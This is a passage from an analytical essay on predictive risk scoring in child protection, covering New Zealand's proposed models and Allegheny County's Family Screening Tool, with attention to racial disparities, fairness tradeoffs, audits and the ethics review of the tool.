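The government remained interested in prediction, however. Werewolf's *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?* (September 2015) reported that an official review of child protection had been asked to explore predictive risk modelling. Meanwhile, the ministry was working on a model for children who had already been reported. In *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*, Rea and Erasmus (2017) estimated that staff were right about 60% of the time when deciding which reports to refer for further assessment,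 and that the model would be right about 6 percentage points more often. The model would also refer more Māori children than staff did, for reasons Rea and Erasmus could not explain.

Their measure of a correct decision was itself open to bias. They counted a child as a genuine concern if the agency intervened further or received another report within two years, so a child was more likely to be counted if neighbours or police watched the family closely.

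In a simulated trial, social workers judged case summaries before and after seeing a score and changed about 15% of their decisions. They responded slightly more to high scores than to low ones, so the tool might increase referrals overall. A few objected that the tool could not account for cultural differences. Rea and Erasmus recommended involving Māori academics and service providers early, before any implementation.

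### Can developers correct the disparity?

New Zealand's modellers had left ethnicity out of their models, partly to avoid racial stereotyping. In *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) argued that this does not work, because other variables carry much of the same information. They described methods that use ethnicity when developing a model to reduce unequal results.

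In *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) tried one of these methods on the records of children reported in the year to March 2018. The ordinary models referred about 77% of Māori children, and referred other children at 62% of the Māori rate. Barmomanesh then limited how far referral and error rates could differ between the two groups, which raised that ratio to 85%.

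The adjusted model referred 80% of the Māori children who had a later recorded concern, compared with 70% under existing practice. But it also referred 52% of those who had no later concern, compared with 43%. So Māori families would face more unnecessary referrals, even after a correction designed to treat them more fairly. This is partly because the model referred more children overall, 64% compared with 53%.

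Another drawback of the correction was that a given score no longer corresponded as closely to the same recorded risk for Māori and other children. When two groups have different rates of recorded concern, an imperfect model's scores generally cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also be wrong equally often for both. Developers have to choose between these two kinds of equality, and neither guarantees fair treatment if the records are biased.

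The debate returned when The Conversation published *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026). The article was about the possible opportunities and dangers of using these tools more actively, now that social workers were under greater strain than ever.

Figures from the Independent Children's Monitor, a New Zealand watchdog, suggest that finding children at risk may not be the main difficulty (LiveNews.co.nz, *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety*, 2026). Māori were 27% of young people in 2024/25, but 57% of those in reports of concern and 68% of those in care. A quarter of the Māori children reported that year had at least ten earlier reports. The child protection agency was also slower to respond to critical and very urgent reports about Māori children.

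Dare had argued that a child gains nothing if the agency does not know about the risk. In these cases somebody had already told the agency, often many times. A score might help staff decide which reports to answer first, but these children also need services. Blank and colleagues had asked the ministry to study the gaps in those services.

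## Allegheny County: Black families and scores given after a report of abuse

New Zealand's ministry tested a model for children who had already been reported, but never used it in practice. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using one in August 2016. Dare and Gambrill reviewed the design before the launch and found it ethically appropriate, provided that the county followed their recommendations (*Ethical Analysis*, 2017).

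Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to child protection involve a Black child, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

### From a call to a score

A report starts when someone, such as a teacher, relative or neighbour, calls the hotline about a child. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) therefore affects only the remaining reports, most of which concern neglect. For these, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out").

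The tool draws on the county's linked records about everyone named in the report, including adults and children the caller did not complain about. The records cover earlier contact with child protection, jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and mental health and addiction services. Race is not one of the variables. The first version predicted whether, within two years, the child would enter foster care if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it did not. Later versions predict only foster care.

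Each child receives a score from 1 to 20, but the screener sees a single result for the household, based on the highest score. Under the current rules, if that score is 18 or more and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves screening the report out. Investigators never see the score, which removes one source of the confirmation bias Dare had worried about, but they still know that a screener thought the report worth pursuing.

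### Unequal need or biased records?

Dare and Gambrill cite the developers' finding that Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. After a report, they were also more likely to be investigated and to enter foster care.

Dare and Gambrill think the significance of this gap depends on its cause. If Black children more often need protection, perhaps because their families are poorer, the gap may not be a concern. If it comes from racial bias, a tool that relies on the records could reinforce that bias. But they add in a footnote that the developers seemed to show that poverty could not fully explain the gap. They do not say what else might explain it.

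Later research suggests that both need and bias contribute. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which racial gaps shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers accounted for income. They also cite a Michigan study in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

### The comparison with stop and search

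Dare and Gambrill's main argument is meant to hold even if some of the records are biased. They begin with American police, who stop and search young Black men more often than young white men and are more likely to arrest them for offences that would get a white man a warning. A model built on the resulting police records rates young Black men as higher risk and recommends stopping more of them, and those stops add to the records.

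A history with child protection might likewise lead the AFST to overstate a family's risk. But they argue that a high AFST score leads a professional to visit the home, establish the actual risk and help with any problems. If the score was too high, the professional should discover this during the visit. They conclude that legitimate worries about biased data in punitive settings do not apply to the AFST.

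The closer look is not enough to support this argument, because a police search is also a way of checking a suspicion. A man with nothing in his pockets goes free, but he has still been searched, and he can fairly complain if the police search his white neighbours half as often. So the difference from policing has to be the help.

In its reply, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) agreed that its aims were protective. But it explained that the "intervention" resulting from a prediction is the investigation, and that staff can identify which families need services only afterwards. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. In about 9% of the neglect reports the county investigated, a child was removed from home within three months.

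The developers wrote in their 2017 report, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), that an investigation may both help and harm, and that society should want as few investigations as possible, other things being equal. To use Dare's earlier comparison with cancer screening, a mistaken flag in Allegheny County is closer to an unnecessary biopsy than to an unneeded offer of home visits.

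Dare and Gambrill recognised part of the problem. They asked what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows, and they made their approval conditional on effective services and adequate staffing. The county shared the concern but said its immediate aim was to identify the right children to investigate. So the help that was supposed to distinguish the AFST from predictive policing depended on services the tool did not provide.

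### Does a closer look correct the score?

Before the county launched its risk model, it could screen out a neglect report involving a child under seven only after a "field screen", a check on the child's safety before deciding whether to investigate. The model's developers found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when a field screen was compulsory, and more inclined to screen them in when it was not. Dare and Gambrill took this as a sign that fuller information corrects bias.

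But when the county launched the tool, it narrowed this rule to children aged three and under. It also made field screens compulsory in some other cases, such as a family's fourth report in two years without an investigation, and encouraged staff to use them whenever they wanted more information.

A correction also has to be entered in the records. The model uses past reports, so a family that an investigator clears may still get a higher score the next time somebody reports them.

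Predicting foster care is also a problem because placement is itself a decision by the agency and a court. If caseworkers are quicker to remove Black children, the model will learn that bias, just as the New Zealand models could learn biased findings. The resulting investigations will then create more opportunities for removal, much as in the policing example. The developers acknowledged that their data mixed a child's underlying risk with the effects of screeners' earlier decisions.

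To check that the scores reflected more than the agency's own behaviour, the developers compared them with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of the children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls, the difference was much smaller (5.25% and 3.79%). In the two years before the hospital visit, assaulted children had an average score of 15.0, compared with 12.0 for children who had fallen.

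This is good evidence that the scores track real harm, since hospital staff made these records independently of the child welfare agency. But the comparison did not separate Black and white children, so it cannot show whether a given score meant the same danger for both.

### After a call or at birth?

Dare and Gambrill thought it better to score children after a report of abuse than to score every child at birth. A report gives at least some grounds for looking further, while at birth there is no particular reason to override the usual need for consent. Waiting for a report also means that the tool opens fewer families' records. Screeners were already entitled to see the same information, so the tool could count as a more effective way of doing something permitted. Dare and Gambrill noted that this argument holds only to the extent that a diligent screener could have found the information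 without the tool.

These are good reasons to think that scoring after a call intrudes less on privacy than scoring at birth. But it may not be gentler on families, since a score after a call can lead to an investigation, while a score at birth can lead to an offer of help. Calls are also not a neutral trigger for scoring, because callers report Black children far out of proportion to their numbers, and about one in eight neglect reports is anonymous.

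The reviewers also asked for rules on using information about people who were not the main concern of a call. The county replied that neither consent nor the use of this information was a relevant concern, because its staff already had access to the data. This reply overlooks that the tool can take an uncle's old jail record into account every time, even though a busy screener may never open it.

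In 2013, Dare argued that a prediction cannot justify compulsion, however accurate it is. The 2017 review says help should be supportive and as unintrusive as possible, but it no longer says families should be free to refuse. It even describes mandated home visits as a welcome chance for staff to exercise judgement. Dare could reply that his earlier argument concerned families nobody had reported, and that opening an inquiry requires less evidence than a court order.

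That reply works when the call itself justifies an investigation. But suppose callers make the same complaint about two families, and the county investigates only one because the father's jail record raises that family's score to 18. The prediction then determines which family is investigated. Dare and Gambrill do not explain why this is permissible when the family cannot refuse.

The county later introduced Hello Baby, a voluntary programme that scores families around a child's birth and lets them opt out. Michael Veale and Deborah Daro reviewed the programme, and in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county promised never to use the programme's scores to decide whether to investigate.

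### Is it wrong not to use the most accurate tool?

Dare and Gambrill conclude that the burden of justification falls on those who would reject a more accurate tool. Such a tool would lead to fewer needless investigations and miss fewer children at risk than screeners' current practice. They therefore see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", and find it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using it. The county singled this out as the most important point in the review.

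Dare and Gambrill are right that rejecting a tool can also harm children. But their conclusion depends on the tool being more accurate than the people it advises. They state that such models outperform even very good professionals, but they don't cite a test against Allegheny's own screeners. The developers showed that the model predicted foster care better than a simple rule. When they flagged every report in which someone had at least two earlier reports in the past year, 15% of the children entered foster care within two years, compared with 27% when they used the model to flag the same number of reports.

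A more accurate tool can still leave Black families worse off if it makes fewer errors overall but more errors about them. For example, screeners might open 100 needless investigations, 50 of them into Black families. A new tool could reduce the total to 80 but raise the number involving Black families to 60.

In the developers' own results, predictions were less accurate for Black children than for other children. The area under the ROC curve was 77% for Black children and 81% for others when predicting foster care, and 67% and 73% when predicting another report.

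The American Civil Liberties Union's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, exposed another weakness in the argument. It used the county's data to examine a later version of the tool. Some of the tool's variables recorded whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits. These records are permanent and unevenly distributed. Someone had been in the county jail in 65% of households with a Black member, compared with 40% of other households.

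When the auditors rebuilt the model without these variables, its accuracy barely changed, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.739 to 0.737. In reports involving five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Taken literally, Dare and Gambrill's principle would mean keeping the variables for that tiny gain in accuracy. It is more sensible to treat the two models as equally accurate and choose the one with the smaller gap. However, most of the gap remained without the variables, which limits the criticism.

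Showing only one result per household had a larger effect. If a caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the child's 15-year-old sibling scores 18, the tool labels the whole household high risk. When the ACLU gave each child a separate score, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households, and differences in household size did not explain the gap. The county had not commented on the findings when the audit appeared.

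### What happened to the racial gap?

The audit examined the tool's recommendations, while Rittenhouse and colleagues studied how screeners used them. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's launch, up to September 2019. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it narrowed by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

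They also looked at the share of all neglect reports that ended in a likely mistake:

| Outcome of the report | White: before → after | Black: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% → 1.2% | 3.0% → 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

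On these measures, errors fell for both groups, which answers the worry that the tool might improve overall accuracy at Black families' expense. But Black families still had higher rates of every kind of error. The first of these rates fell by 22% for white children and by 11% for Black children, which fits with the tool mainly adding high-risk white families to those investigated.

The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The estimate is statistically significant only by a looser standard than the usual one.

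There are other reasons for caution. The narrowing in screening decisions faded over time, except among the highest-scoring reports. Placing a child in foster care and substantiating an allegation are again decisions by the system, so these outcomes may carry the bias the study was meant to measure. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company.

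The study also states that, to the researchers' knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. But the county changed its field-screen rules at the launch, according to both its 2017 response and the developers' own report. The developers had linked field screens to smaller racial gaps, so some of the change may have come from the new rules. The strong effect among the highest-scoring reports does point to the tool, because it recommends investigating those reports by default.

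An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned from two Stanford researchers, was less favourable. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), it found that accuracy improved at first but part of the gain disappeared, and that there were no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. The evaluation covered only 17 months after the launch, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

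Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used a stronger design in Colorado, where they randomly varied whether staff could see a similar tool's scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the scores reduced children's hospital stays for injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with child protection. But only 4% of the children involved with child protection there were Black, and the trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

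### When screeners disagree with the score

Under county policy, a score should never override a worker's judgement. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes the kind of case that needs this judgement. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine use and an unsupervised one-year-old, and records confirmed that the parents had once had drug problems. But a visitor found out more, most of which the screener could not have learned from old records. The house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and was at home full time, and the father had a job, although he said he was using drugs again.

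An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center in 2022 described research on what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. The tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children, while investigating a similar share of reports overall. The screeners' actual decisions produced a smaller gap. According to the ACLU audit, some screeners disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty.

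Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work alone. The two findings are compatible. Before the launch, screeners were more likely to investigate Black families than white families with similar scores, and the default for high scores made their decisions about the two groups more alike. The tool's own recommendations were also uneven between the groups, and screeners corrected some of them. Together, the studies suggest that screeners using the tool treated the two groups more equally than screeners or the tool would have alone.

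According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the AFST was still in use in late October 2026. By then, Oregon had stopped using a child-welfare algorithm and California had dropped plans for one, partly because of concerns about race. The county's page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts removal from home. The page also cites Dare and Gambrill's review as independent, although the developers' report names both in the consortium that won the contract.
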